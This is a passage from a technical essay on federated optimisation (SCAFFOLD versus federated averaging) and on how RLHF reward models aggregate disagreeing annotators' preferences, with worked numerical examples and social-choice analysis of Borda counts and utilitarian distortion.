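and δ is the largest difference between a client's curvature and the average curvature. More local steps reduce the first term until H reaches about β/δ, after which they mostly waste computation. The clients' optima may be any distance apart. Tovmasvan and colleagues extended this pattern to convex losses that are not quadratic, and proved matching lower bounds for the versions of SCAFFOLD they analysed. Control variates therefore make large differences between the clients' optima harmless, but large differences in curvature still limit how much communication local training can save.

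Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, divided among 100 clients. For the most uneven split, they sorted the images by label, so each client had only a few kinds of character. For the other splits, they distributed 10% or 100% of the images at random. They trained a logistic regression model with 20 clients per round, tuned the step size separately for each method, and counted the rounds needed to reach 50% test accuracy. One pass over a client's data took five local steps.

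| Local passes per round | Sorted: SCAFFOLD | Sorted: FedAvg | 10% random: SCAFFOLD | 10% random: FedAvg | All random: SCAFFOLD | All random: FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 258 | 62 | 74 | 60 | 83 |
| 5 | 152 | 428 | 20 | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 286 | 711 | 16 | 25 | 7 | 6 |
| 20 | 266 | over 1,000 | 11 | 18 | 4 | 4 |

The one-step method, which takes a single step per round with no local training, needed 317, 365 and 416 rounds on the three splits. On the sorted data, federated averaging was slower than the one-step method when it used five or more local passes, while SCAFFOLD was always faster. But SCAFFOLD also did best there with the least local training, and by ten passes it had lost most of its advantage over the one-step method. On the random split, federated averaging and SCAFFOLD were almost equal, as expected when there is little drift to correct.

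SCAFFOLD also performed better when few clients took part in each round. On the sorted data with five local passes, it needed 143 rounds to reach 45% accuracy with 20 clients per round and 790 with one. Federated averaging needed 179 rounds with 20 clients and did not reach 45% within 1,000 rounds with one. The advantage was smaller for a two-layer neural network on the sorted data, where SCAFFOLD's best accuracy was 80.1% and federated averaging's was 78.7%. Karimireddy and colleagues described the neural network results as preliminary.

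### The bias from noisy gradients

The argument that SCAFFOLD comes to rest only at θ* assumed exact gradients. With noisy gradients and a fixed step size, both the model and the control variates keep fluctuating. Mangold and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that the variance of SCAFFOLD's model has a leading term proportional to γ/N, plus terms of higher order in γ that need not shrink as clients are added. Adding clients therefore reduces the number of gradients each client must compute to reach a given accuracy, but only up to a maximum number of clients. Quadratic losses have no such maximum. For other losses, the maximum is lower when the curvature changes faster from point to point.

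Mangold and colleagues ran SCAFFOLD with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 clients, half drawing their data from one source and half from another. In linear regression, where the loss is quadratic, the error kept falling up to 10,000 clients. In logistic regression, it stopped falling after 1,000. SCAFFOLD was more accurate than federated averaging throughout.

The average position of the model is also biased. The leading part of this bias is the stochastic bias of federated averaging with identical clients, and it falls as 1/N. The 2025 paper left the next part inside an error term. Tang and Peng (2026), in *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning*, calculated it for clients with identical losses. For a single parameter, their result says that the bias is approximately

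−(tv/a) × [γ/(4aN) + kγ²],

where a is the curvature at θ*, t is the third derivative of the loss and v is the variance of the gradient noise. The coefficient k does not contain N:

- federated averaging: k = (H − 1)/4
- SCAFFOLD: k = (H − 1)(5H − 1)/(12H)

With H = 10, k is 2.25 for federated averaging and about 3.68 for SCAFFOLD. SCAFFOLD, which removes heterogeneity bias, therefore increases this part of the stochastic bias by 50% to 67%, depending on H.

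The increase comes from noise in the control variates. After h local steps, accumulated gradient noise gives each local model a variance of about hγ²v. With many clients, each control variate also has an error with variance of about v/H, and the client repeats it at every step of the round. After h steps, this adds h²γ²v/H to the variance. The errors sum to zero across clients, so they cancel in the server's average, but each local model still moves further from θ*. On an asymmetric loss, this enlarges the shift that all the clients share. For γ = 0.01, H = 10 and a = 1, the part that does not depend on N becomes the larger one at about seven clients, compared with about 11 for federated averaging.

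Tang and Peng show that their formula for SCAFFOLD still holds when the clients' losses differ by linear terms, which move the optima apart without changing the curvature. In this case, SCAFFOLD completely corrects for the different optima, leaving the same stochastic bias as if the clients were identical.

### Extrapolating from two step sizes

The leading terms of both biases are proportional to the step size γ. If a model trained with step size γ is off by some amount, one trained with 2γ should be off by about twice as much, and the difference between them estimates the error. Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, an old technique from numerical analysis, uses this to cancel the error. Mangold and colleagues' 2024 paper applies it to federated averaging by training twice and reporting

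2θ(γ) − θ(2γ),

where θ(γ) is the model from the run with step size γ.

In the two-client example with H = 10, federated averaging settles at 2.932 for γ = 0.01 and at 2.864 for γ = 0.02. Extrapolating from these gives 2 × 2.932 − 2.864 = 3.000. The shift is less closely proportional to γ when the steps are larger. With γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the runs settle at 2.39 and 2.11, and extrapolation gives 2.68, which removes only about half of the shift.

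Mangold and colleagues compared plain federated averaging, extrapolation and SCAFFOLD on two artificial classification tasks with ten clients. They used logistic regression, one example per gradient, a step size of 0.01, and either 10 or 100 local steps. In the first task, all clients drew from the same two widely scattered clouds of points, so the gradients were noisy but the clients were alike. Extrapolation reduced the bias, but SCAFFOLD did not. In the second task, described earlier, half of the clients had shuffled labels. SCAFFOLD removed the heterogeneity bias, while extrapolation removed only part of it. The two methods therefore complement each other, although neither experiment combined them.

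Extrapolation needs no storage on the clients, but it doubles the training and amplifies noise. If the two runs are independent and their variances are proportional to their step sizes, the extrapolated model has six times the variance of the run with step size γ, so averaging the model over many rounds helps. With very many clients, extrapolation can increase the stochastic bias. The term kγ² in Tang and Peng's formula grows fourfold when the step size doubles, so extrapolation turns it into 2kγ² − 4kγ² = −2kγ², which has twice the original magnitude and the opposite sign.

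### The cost of stored corrections

Each control variate is as large as the model, and each client must store its own between rounds. Sending control variates as well as models doubles the communication per round. *Not All Federated Learning Algorithms Are Created Equal* (Baumgart, Shin and colleagues, 2024) measured six methods on a system that sent models between separate processes. With 100 clients training an image classifier, SCAFFOLD took 34% longer than federated averaging to complete 100 rounds. On heterogeneous data, it also failed in many runs unless the clients used a smaller learning rate or gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update.

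Storage is a bigger obstacle when clients rarely return. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles et al., 2020) states that SCAFFOLD does not work if clients cannot keep information between rounds, which may be the case for phones. Training for the mobile keyboard described earlier reached at most 1.5 million phones out of more than a billion, so most participating phones would probably have taken part only once. A phone in its first round has c_i = 0. The server's c would also be close to zero, because it averages over all N phones and at least 99.8% of them would never have reported a value. SCAFFOLD would then behave almost exactly like federated averaging while sending twice as much data.

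Clients that do return may have outdated control variates. Tovmasvan and colleagues prove that if only the participating clients refresh their control variates, SCAFFOLD can lose part of the benefit of local steps, even with exact gradients and identical clients. A client could avoid storing a control variate by computing its gradient at θ at the start of each round, but the server would then need an extra exchange to compute the average gradient at θ.

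A developer who holds all annotators' labels in one dataset has no storage problem, but also does not need the corrections.

### SCAFFOLD and federated averaging on ordinary data

Wang and colleagues observe that the two methods perform about equally on many realistic datasets. They base this on experiments by Reddi and colleagues, who tuned the learning rates of all their methods in the same way. Reddi and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair for phones, because their simulated clients could store control variates. That should favour SCAFFOLD, so its lack of a clear advantage is stronger evidence that the methods perform about equally. Wang and colleagues measured near-zero average drift on such data, which is one explanation for the result.

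*How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, by Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), offers another explanation for SCAFFOLD's difficulties with deep networks. SCAFFOLD relies on gradients from the previous round being roughly right in the current one. How quickly they go out of date depends on the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature. The theory requires sharpness to stay below a constant times 1/(γH). But when a neural network trains on a hard task, sharpness tends to rise to a level set mainly by the learning rate. Khandelwal and colleagues found that this level hardly depends on H, the number of local steps, so the condition fails when H is large.

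The experiments compared federated averaging with SCAFFOLD on eight clients holding very different data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, federated averaging reached a slightly lower training loss in all six settings, for example 0.87 against 0.96. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits where sharpness fell during training, SCAFFOLD's loss was about 8 to 140 times lower. The error in SCAFFOLD's estimate of the average gradient rose and fell with sharpness on CIFAR-10, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.81, while federated averaging showed almost no such relationship. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the networks were small, the datasets had at most 1,250 images, and the two tasks differ in more than sharpness.

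Other recent results are mixed. Tovmasvan and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, and compared SCAFFOLD with minibatch SGD rather than with federated averaging. SCAFFOLD was more accurate when clients had random shares of the images, but less accurate when they had very different mixtures of classes. The best step size they found for SCAFFOLD was 0.2 with random shares and 0.00003 with different mixtures. *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that SCAFFOLD clearly beat federated averaging on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, though it did not give the methods equal computation.

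These recent comparisons all divided a standard dataset among artificial clients rather than using data that real users had produced separately. SCAFFOLD helped on some tasks and failed on others, but these results do not overturn the earlier finding of rough equality on naturally divided data.

### The correction has a fixed target

All of these experiments measure how well a method fits the pooled data, and control variates are designed for the same goal. The ideal control variate cancels client i's gradient at θ*, whatever caused it. In Mangold and colleagues' second task, half of the clients had shuffled labels, and SCAFFOLD succeeded by reaching the optimum of a loss that counts those labels as much as the correct ones. If the clients were annotators, the correction would be the same for a careless annotator and one with a considered minority view.

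SCAFFOLD also doesn't provide a reason to prefer the pooled optimum to some other compromise. In the two-client example, the pooled optimum is 3 because the client whose optimum is 4 has the steeper loss. If the two clients' optima should count equally, the right answer is 2. Federated averaging with 50 local steps settles at 2.01, and adding control variates would move the model to 3.

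## What one reward model learns from annotators who disagree

Developers who train a reward model on one common dataset avoid client drift, so with enough labels their model approaches the pooled optimum, the model that best predicts the pool's choices. But that model can rank responses differently from the annotators' average utility, and adding annotators of the same kinds does not remove the difference.

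### An average of logistic curves

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, with a utility difference of +1, while the other 30% prefer B, with a difference of −3. The units are those of the Bradley–Terry formula, so annotators in the larger group choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and those in the smaller group with probability σ(−3) = 0.047. The pool as a whole chooses A at a rate of

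0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526.

With unlimited data, a single reward model matches this rate by giving A a reward that is higher by log(0.526/0.474) = 0.10. But the average utility difference is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.20.

The fitted reward favours A, while average utility favours B. They can differ because the logistic function is nonlinear, so averaging the annotators' choice probabilities is not the same as applying the function to their average utility difference. If every annotator had the average difference of −0.20, the pool would choose A only 45% of the time.

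The mismatch comes from the shape of σ, which is almost a straight line near zero but flattens on both sides. People who already choose B 95% of the time can hardly choose it more often, however strong their preference becomes. If the smaller group's difference were −100 instead of −3, the average would fall to −29.3, but the pool would still choose A 51% of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use this kind of two-group example to show that the loss to the population can be arbitrarily large.

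The problem almost disappears when preferences are weak. With differences of +0.1 and −0.3, the fitted reward is −0.0194 and the average utility difference is −0.02. This is because how often people waver shows how strong their preference is, while near-certain choices show only its direction.

With 100 annotators who each give one label, B gets the higher fitted reward about 27% of the time by chance. With 10,000 annotators, this almost never happens. Adding annotators therefore makes the model more reliably favour the response with the lower average utility. With a million annotators in the same proportions, the fitted reward would be within about 0.004 of +0.10.

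This gap is separate from the heterogeneity bias of federated averaging, because the model is already at the pooled optimum. The gap is between that optimum and a different target, so SCAFFOLD would not change it.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that reinforcement learning can also magnify a small error in the reward. Under the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy multiplies that model's odds of A against B by e^(d/λ), where d is A's reward minus B's and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the starting model produces A and B equally often. Training on the fitted reward raises A's share to 74%, whereas training on average utility would cut it to 12%.

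### Decided annotators count for less

A real reward model learns from many different pairs of responses. Aouad and colleagues worked out how much each annotator then influences the result in a simple model. Each response has a list of numerical features, which might include its length or its politeness, and an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of these features. The weights make up that person's utility vector, u_c. If the feature differences between the two responses in a pair follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, the fitted reward vector points in the same direction as

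(1/N) Σ k_c u_c,

where k_c is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs, and p is the probability that annotator c chooses the first response. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who might as well toss a coin, and about 0.05 for someone who makes the same choice 95% of the time. The fit therefore averages people's utility vectors, but gives less weight to those whose preferences are more decided.

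The same factor is the curvature of the logistic loss for a single comparison. In the earlier two-client example, the pooled optimum was closer to the optimum of the client whose loss curved more sharply. Annotators with strong preferences have flatter losses near their own optima, so they have less influence on the pooled optimum.

For example, suppose half of the annotators have the utility vector (2, −1) and the other half have (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), because their opposite views on the second feature cancel. If the features are independent with unit variance, k_c is 0.141 for the first half and 0.207 for the second half, whose preferences are weaker. The fitted reward points in the direction (1, 0.23), which is 13 degrees from the average. It rewards the second feature even though the annotators' average weight on it is zero.

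As an annotator's utility vector grows, their total pull on the fit levels off, because the vector's weight falls only as fast as the vector grows. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten, starting from a vector of length 1, increases their pull on the fit by a factor of about 1.9, compared with a factor of ten in the average utility. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that the fit ignores the most decided annotators in the limit.

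The weighted average above equals the average weight times the average utility vector, plus the covariance between weights and utility vectors. As with client drift, the outcome depends on a correlation, here between how decided people are and what they want. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero in the population, and the fitted reward approaches the right direction as annotators are added. If they are related, as in the example, adding annotators does not remove the error.

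Aouad and colleagues also measured the error in a simulation. They had a language model play 200 personas, each based on a real person's survey answers, and estimate how likely each persona was to prefer one chatbot response to another. Standard fitting on 200,000 labels gave a reward vector that was 63 degrees from the personas' true average and misranked about 12% of the pairs. When the researchers increased the variance between personas twelvefold, the angle rose to 74 degrees and the share of misranked pairs to 18%. The vectors had 2,880 components, so some of the angle probably comes from limited data rather than disagreement.

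### The ranking follows the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks responses exactly by their Borda counts, provided it can assign any reward to any response. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another response drawn from the comparison set. The result requires no assumption about features.

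Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the reward of one response, y, rises slightly. The loss changes in proportion to the difference between the rate at which the model predicts y will beat other responses and the rate at which y actually beats them. At the optimum this difference is zero, so

Borda count of y = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where z is a response drawn from the comparison set. The right-hand side increases with r(y) and depends on y in no other way, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Similarly, in a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings put the players in order of their total scores.

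In practice, a reward model is a neural network that generalises from a sample of comparisons, so it only approximates the Borda ranking.

Borda counts can be quite different from average utilities. If annotators never make mistakes, a response's Borda count is its average percentile rank across the annotators' orderings. A response therefore gains as much when an annotator finds it slightly better than the next one as when the annotator finds it far better.

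Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way if people's deviations from the average utility look like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The rankings can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility but the lower Borda count.

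Borda counts can also favour a response that no group strongly prefers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equal groups of annotators. The first group gives long summaries a utility of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. But a medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda count.

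### The choice of comparisons changes the ranking

A response's Borda count depends on the other responses in the comparison set, so it can change when the set changes. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two groups of annotators of equal size.

| Response | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average utility | Rate of beating C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 57% |
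| B | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 52% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | – |

B has the highest average utility and narrowly beats A, winning 50.2% of their direct comparisons. But A beats C more often than B does. Group 2 already chooses B over C more than 99% of the time, so its very high utility for B adds almost nothing to B's win rate. The fitted ranking of A and B therefore depends on how often C appears. If A and B are equally common, B gets the higher reward when C makes up 2% of the comparison set, but A gets it when C makes up 4%.

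Shirali and colleagues stress that this happens even with infinite data and with every pair of responses represented. Collecting more labels therefore wouldn't fix it. The result also depends on how noisy the annotators' choices are. With equal shares of all three responses, the fit ranks A above B. Halving all the utility differences makes choices noisier and puts B first.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one survey question, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four answers that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated separate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who lean to neither party. When all four answers were equally common in the comparison set, the third had the highest Borda count, although it was each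 group's second or third choice. The fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the comparison set from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, changing the mix of answers in the comparison set could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of those 306, shifting less than 23% of the comparison set was enough. But in most questions, the mix did not affect the ranking. The test is also indirect, because respondents picked one answer from a list rather than comparing pairs, and the rewards came from a model of how people make such picks.

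In RLHF, a language model usually generates the responses in the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues warn that a model often produces many paraphrases of one answer, and each extra paraphrase gives that answer more weight. A developer can correct this by sampling responses differently, but not by hiring more people to label the same pairs.

### Populations that no method can tell apart

A different fitting method could not reliably recover average utility from the same labels. A second population, in which every annotator has a utility difference of +0.104, would choose A 52.6% of the time, just as the 70/30 population does. If each annotator gives one anonymous label, datasets of any size from the two populations are statistically identical. But average utility favours B in the 70/30 population and A in the second, so any method that gives the same answer to the same data is wrong about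 one of them.

Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous model of choice, with as few as two responses and two types of annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version in which annotators always choose the response they prefer. Gölz and colleagues extend the argument to measure how much average utility a method can lose.

The impossibility applies to populations in general, but assumptions about the population can sometimes avoid it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews results on pools with a few distinct groups. If there are exactly two groups and at least five responses, the win rates for all pairs determine both groups' rewards, except in special cases. Five responses give ten pairwise win rates and nine unknowns: four reward differences for each group and the size of one group. Four responses give only six win rates for seven unknowns. However,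 a real pool of annotators may not divide into two groups, and the labels alone may not be enough to determine how many groups there are.

The argument also depends on the labels being anonymous. Developers who know which labels came from the same person have more information, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons per person would be enough.

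### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person chooses A over B with probability

σ(β(u(A) − u(B))).

Here β measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities, and no longer means the maximum curvature. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any response offers, divided by the average utility of what the method selects, for the worst possible population and an unlimited number of annotators. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, while a distortion of 4 means that, in the worst case, people get a quarter of the average utility they could have had.

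If each person gives one comparison and there are many responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Their proof constructs a population whose labels contain no information. Let β = 5, and suppose that 9.2% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 90.8% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.04. The minority choose A over any alternative 99.3% of the time and the majority choose it 45% of the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons overall. Everyone is indifferent among the other responses, so each of those also wins 50% of the time against any other.

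Every label is therefore equally likely to favor either response, so a method can find A only by guessing. A's average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 of every other response. If people give several comparisons each, a method might identify the minority from patterns in their answers. The lower bound still holds for RLHF, which does not use such patterns.

RLHF's distortion is higher than this minimum. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF selects the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least about β when β is large. Their upper bound was the square of the expression above. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves an upper bound of twice the expression, which is smaller than the square once β exceeds about 3.8. This bound applies when every pair of responses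 is compared equally often.

| β | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Lower bound for every method | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The losses are small when choices are noisy, for the same reason that the fitted reward was nearly right when preferences were weak.

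The penalty can make the worst case much worse. Suppose β = 5 and there are three responses, A, B and C. Their utilities are 0.2, 0 and 1 for 97% of people, and 0, 1 and 0 for the other 3%. C has the highest average utility, and A's average (0.194) is well above B's (0.03). People prefer A to B in 71% of direct comparisons. But B beats C 3.6% of the time, while A beats C 3.2% of the time, because the minority strongly prefer B to C. If C is 200 times as common in the comparison set as A or B, the comparisons with C dominate, and the fitted reward ranks B above A.

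Now suppose the starting model almost never produces C. The penalty keeps C rare, so training mostly shifts probability between A and B, and it favours B. People get less than a sixth of the average utility that A would give them. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and that it can be unlimited if developers do not draw the two responses in a pair independently.

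This construction requires comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's output. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators ranked responses from the team's own model, which should keep the two fairly close, although reusing old comparisons for a newer model would move them apart. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, focuses on this mismatch and analyses a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the original one on distortion, so the newer paper refines the first result more than it disputes it.

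### Whether the gap is a bias

In the 70/30 example, the pooled fit correctly estimates the population's choice rate and matches the preference of 70% of the annotators. B is the right answer only if the stronger preference of 30% of people should outweigh the weaker preference of the other 70%.

The labels do not show that the smaller group's preference is stronger. A utility difference of −3 means only that these annotators choose B 95% of the time. They may care a great deal, or care no more than the others but judge more consistently. Suppose the smaller group's real difference is −1, and its members' choices follow their utilities three times as closely. The labels would be the same, but the average utility difference would be +0.40, and the fitted reward would correctly favour A. To average utilities across people, a developer has to assume that the same consistency reflects the same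 strength of feeling in everyone.

Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, follow the rules of expected utility. If society is also indifferent whenever every individual is, and treats people symmetrically, it must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. However, Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles. Aouad and colleagues infer theirs from how consistently people choose, and they acknowledge that these utilities describe outcomes that involve no risk.

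Shirali and colleagues instead argue that because comparisons reveal each person's rewards only up to an added constant, a sensible target should not depend on these arbitrary constants. They show that only a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant, meets this condition, which rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off person, for instance. They consider equal weights the natural choice, but say the choice of target is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

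The Borda count has the advantages of measuring a response against each person's own alternatives and limiting each person to at most one full vote in any comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", even though their Pell Grant example shows the downside of ignoring them. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours responses that are broadly acceptable over ones that divide people. The classic objection is that this rewards blandness, as with the medium-length summaries. Under Borda, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

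Supporters of majority rule have a different objection to Borda, which is that it can reject the option most people like best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Borda gives a colour one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, so red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would win. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that an alignment method should choose blue in both cases.

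Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several labels for each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. The loss function stays the same, but the reward model then ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote (the Copeland rule). Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound on distortion for Copeland as for Borda, so their worst-case guarantee gives no reason to prefer either.

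Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to combine labels depends on the role annotators play. If they stand in for the designers, who cannot judge every response themselves, the combined label should match what the designers would have said, and disagreement is mostly noise. If annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, a majority may be more reliable than an individual. If they provide evidence about a community's opinions, the developer wants to know how opinion is divided. If they have authority to decide on behalf of the public, like a small legislature, majority rule is a natural starting point, provided they are a representative sample.

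The estimate of 0.526 is not automatically biased in any of these roles. It is biased if the developer wants to know how much people benefit from each response on average and utilities are comparable between people. In that case, the fitted reward has the wrong sign in the 70/30 example, however many annotators there are. Coyne recommends that developers separate the aspects of a response that annotators judge and decide what role the labels play for each one. For instance, the same people might provide evidence about whether a medical answer is accurate and have authority over how blunt it should be.

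## What would happen if each annotator's model were trained separately

Client drift could affect a reward model if a developer trained separate models on different people's labels and then averaged the models, perhaps because the labels had to stay on the annotators' devices. In the 70/30 example, enough separate training would move the result away from the pooled optimum and towards average utility. This apparent improvement depends on a simple reward model and many labels from every annotator.

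### Mixed batches correspond to one local step

Standard reward-model training corresponds to H = 1, so it has no heterogeneity bias: each batch's gradient averages gradients from several annotators at the same parameters. This holds even when batches are not perfectly mixed. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the comparisons for one prompt together, so as many as 36 comparisons in a batch could come from one person. But the next step started from the shared model again, with other prompts, so the gradient averaged over many batches is still the pooled gradient. Disagreement between annotators acts as gradient noise, which makes the model fluctuate and can cause a small stochastic bias. Both effects shrink as the step size shrinks.

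A developer who trained on all of one annotator's labels before starting on the next's would lose this protection. The model would move towards each annotator's preferences in turn, and the last few annotators would have the most influence on the final model.

### The curvature of a preference loss

Client drift depends mainly on whether clients with steeper losses also pull in a particular direction. Mangold and colleagues derived their bias formula for federated learning in general. The application to preference data below is not from their paper.

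Suppose the reward is linear, so a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features and θ is the list of weights. For one comparison, let d be the features of A minus those of B, so that z = θ·d is the difference in reward. The loss is −log σ(z) if the annotator chooses A and −log σ(−z) if the annotator chooses B. These are related by

−log σ(−z) = −log σ(z) + z.

Changing the label therefore adds z to the loss. Since z is linear in θ, it changes the slope of the loss but not its curvature. Either way, the curvature is

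σ(z)(1 − σ(z))·ddᵀ,

where ddᵀ is the matrix of products of the feature differences. It depends on the pair of responses and the current parameters, but not on the choice.

If all annotators see the same distribution of pairs, their losses have the same curvature at every θ, however much they disagree. Every curvature difference in the formula for b_h is then zero, so b_h is zero. This is consistent with the earlier finding that decided annotators have flatter losses near their own optima, because annotators' optima are at different values of θ and the curvature varies with θ.

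Some drift remains at higher order. During local training the annotators' models move apart and reach places where the logistic loss curves differently. For a single pair of responses, expanding the local steps to the next order gives a shift of about

(2p − 1)·γ²V(H − 1)(2H − 1)/12,

where p is the pool's rate of choosing A and V is the variance of the annotators' individual rates. This term grows with the square of γH and does not contain the number of annotators. It is small when the pool is almost evenly split. In the 70/30 example, with γ = 0.1 and H = 10, the actual shift is only +0.0003.

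The first-order term returns if annotators see different pairs, for example because they write their own prompts. Suppose a reward model has one feature, length in hundreds of words. Half the annotators ask quick questions, compare responses that differ by 100 words, and give length a weight of +1. The other half ask for reports, compare responses that differ by 200 words, and give length a weight of −0.5. The second group's losses have about four times the curvature at the pooled optimum, because curvature grows with the square of the feature difference.

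The pooled optimum is a weight of −0.187. With γ = 0.1 and H = 10, federated averaging settles at −0.112, a shift of 0.074, which matches the first-order formula. Adding more annotators of both kinds would not change the result. The shift would largely disappear if the two groups exchanged half their prompts, since both would then judge the same mixture of pairs. In a real pool, the size of the shift would depend on how closely people's prompts are related to their values.

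### The 70/30 pool under local training

Longer local training makes the higher-order drift visible even when everyone judges the same pair. In the 70/30 example, the larger group has a utility difference of +1 in favour of A and the smaller group has −3. The pooled optimum is +0.104, although average utility favours B by 0.20. Assume that each annotator has enough labels to give exact gradients. An annotator who chooses A with probability p_c then takes local steps of the form

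θ ← θ + γ(p_c − σ(θ)).

With γ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Local steps H | Larger group's models end each round at | Smaller group's models end each round at | Average settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.37 | +0.104 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −1.98 | +0.044 |
| 20 | 0.99 | −2.48 | −0.052 |
| 50 | 1.00 | −2.89 | −0.168 |
| No limit | 1.00 | −3.00 | −0.200 |

The average changes sign between 14 and 15 local steps, and the model then favours B. An annotator can move the model by less than one unit in a single step, however strong the preference. With more local steps, the larger group's models soon stop because they have less far to go, while the smaller group's models keep moving towards −3. The strength of the preference therefore has a growing effect on the average.

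With one-shot averaging, each annotator's model learns that person's own utility difference, and averaging the models gives the average utility difference. The same holds for a linear reward with several features. In the earlier example of two equal groups with utility vectors (2, −1) and (0, 1), one-shot averaging would give exactly (1, 0), whereas the pooled fit pointed 13 degrees away from it.

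Adding local steps does not always bring the model closer to average utility. With two local steps, the reward difference in the 70/30 example settles about 0.0002 above the pooled optimum, slightly further from average utility. The second-order formula predicts this direction because it pushes the reward difference away from zero whatever the average utility is. The reward difference starts moving towards the average utility of −0.20 at three steps.

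The number of annotators doesn't change these figures. Seven annotators of the first kind and three of the second give the same table as 700,000 and 300,000. If the developer recruits at random, the proportions vary a little, and adding annotators reduces only that variation.

SCAFFOLD gives +0.104 at every H. Its ideal control variate for an annotator is the gap between the pool's rate of choosing A and that person's own rate. Subtracting it turns the annotator's gradient into

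σ(θ) − 0.526,

so everyone trains as if they chose A 52.6% of the time, like the pool as a whole. Mangold and colleagues' 2025 paper guarantees convergence only when γH times the sum of the largest and smallest curvature is at most 1, which would allow no more than three local steps here. In this simple example SCAFFOLD converges for any H, because the difference between the two groups' corrected choice rates shrinks in every round.

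SCAFFOLD therefore helps if the aim is to predict the pool's choices, because it removes the error of 0.30 that one-shot averaging makes. If the aim is to estimate average utility, the pooled optimum is itself off by 0.30, and SCAFFOLD keeps that error.

### Neural reward models

If each reward model is linear in its parameters, averaging the annotators' parameters is the same as averaging their rewards. In a neural network the two differ, and one-shot averaging need not give the annotators' average utility even with unlimited labels.

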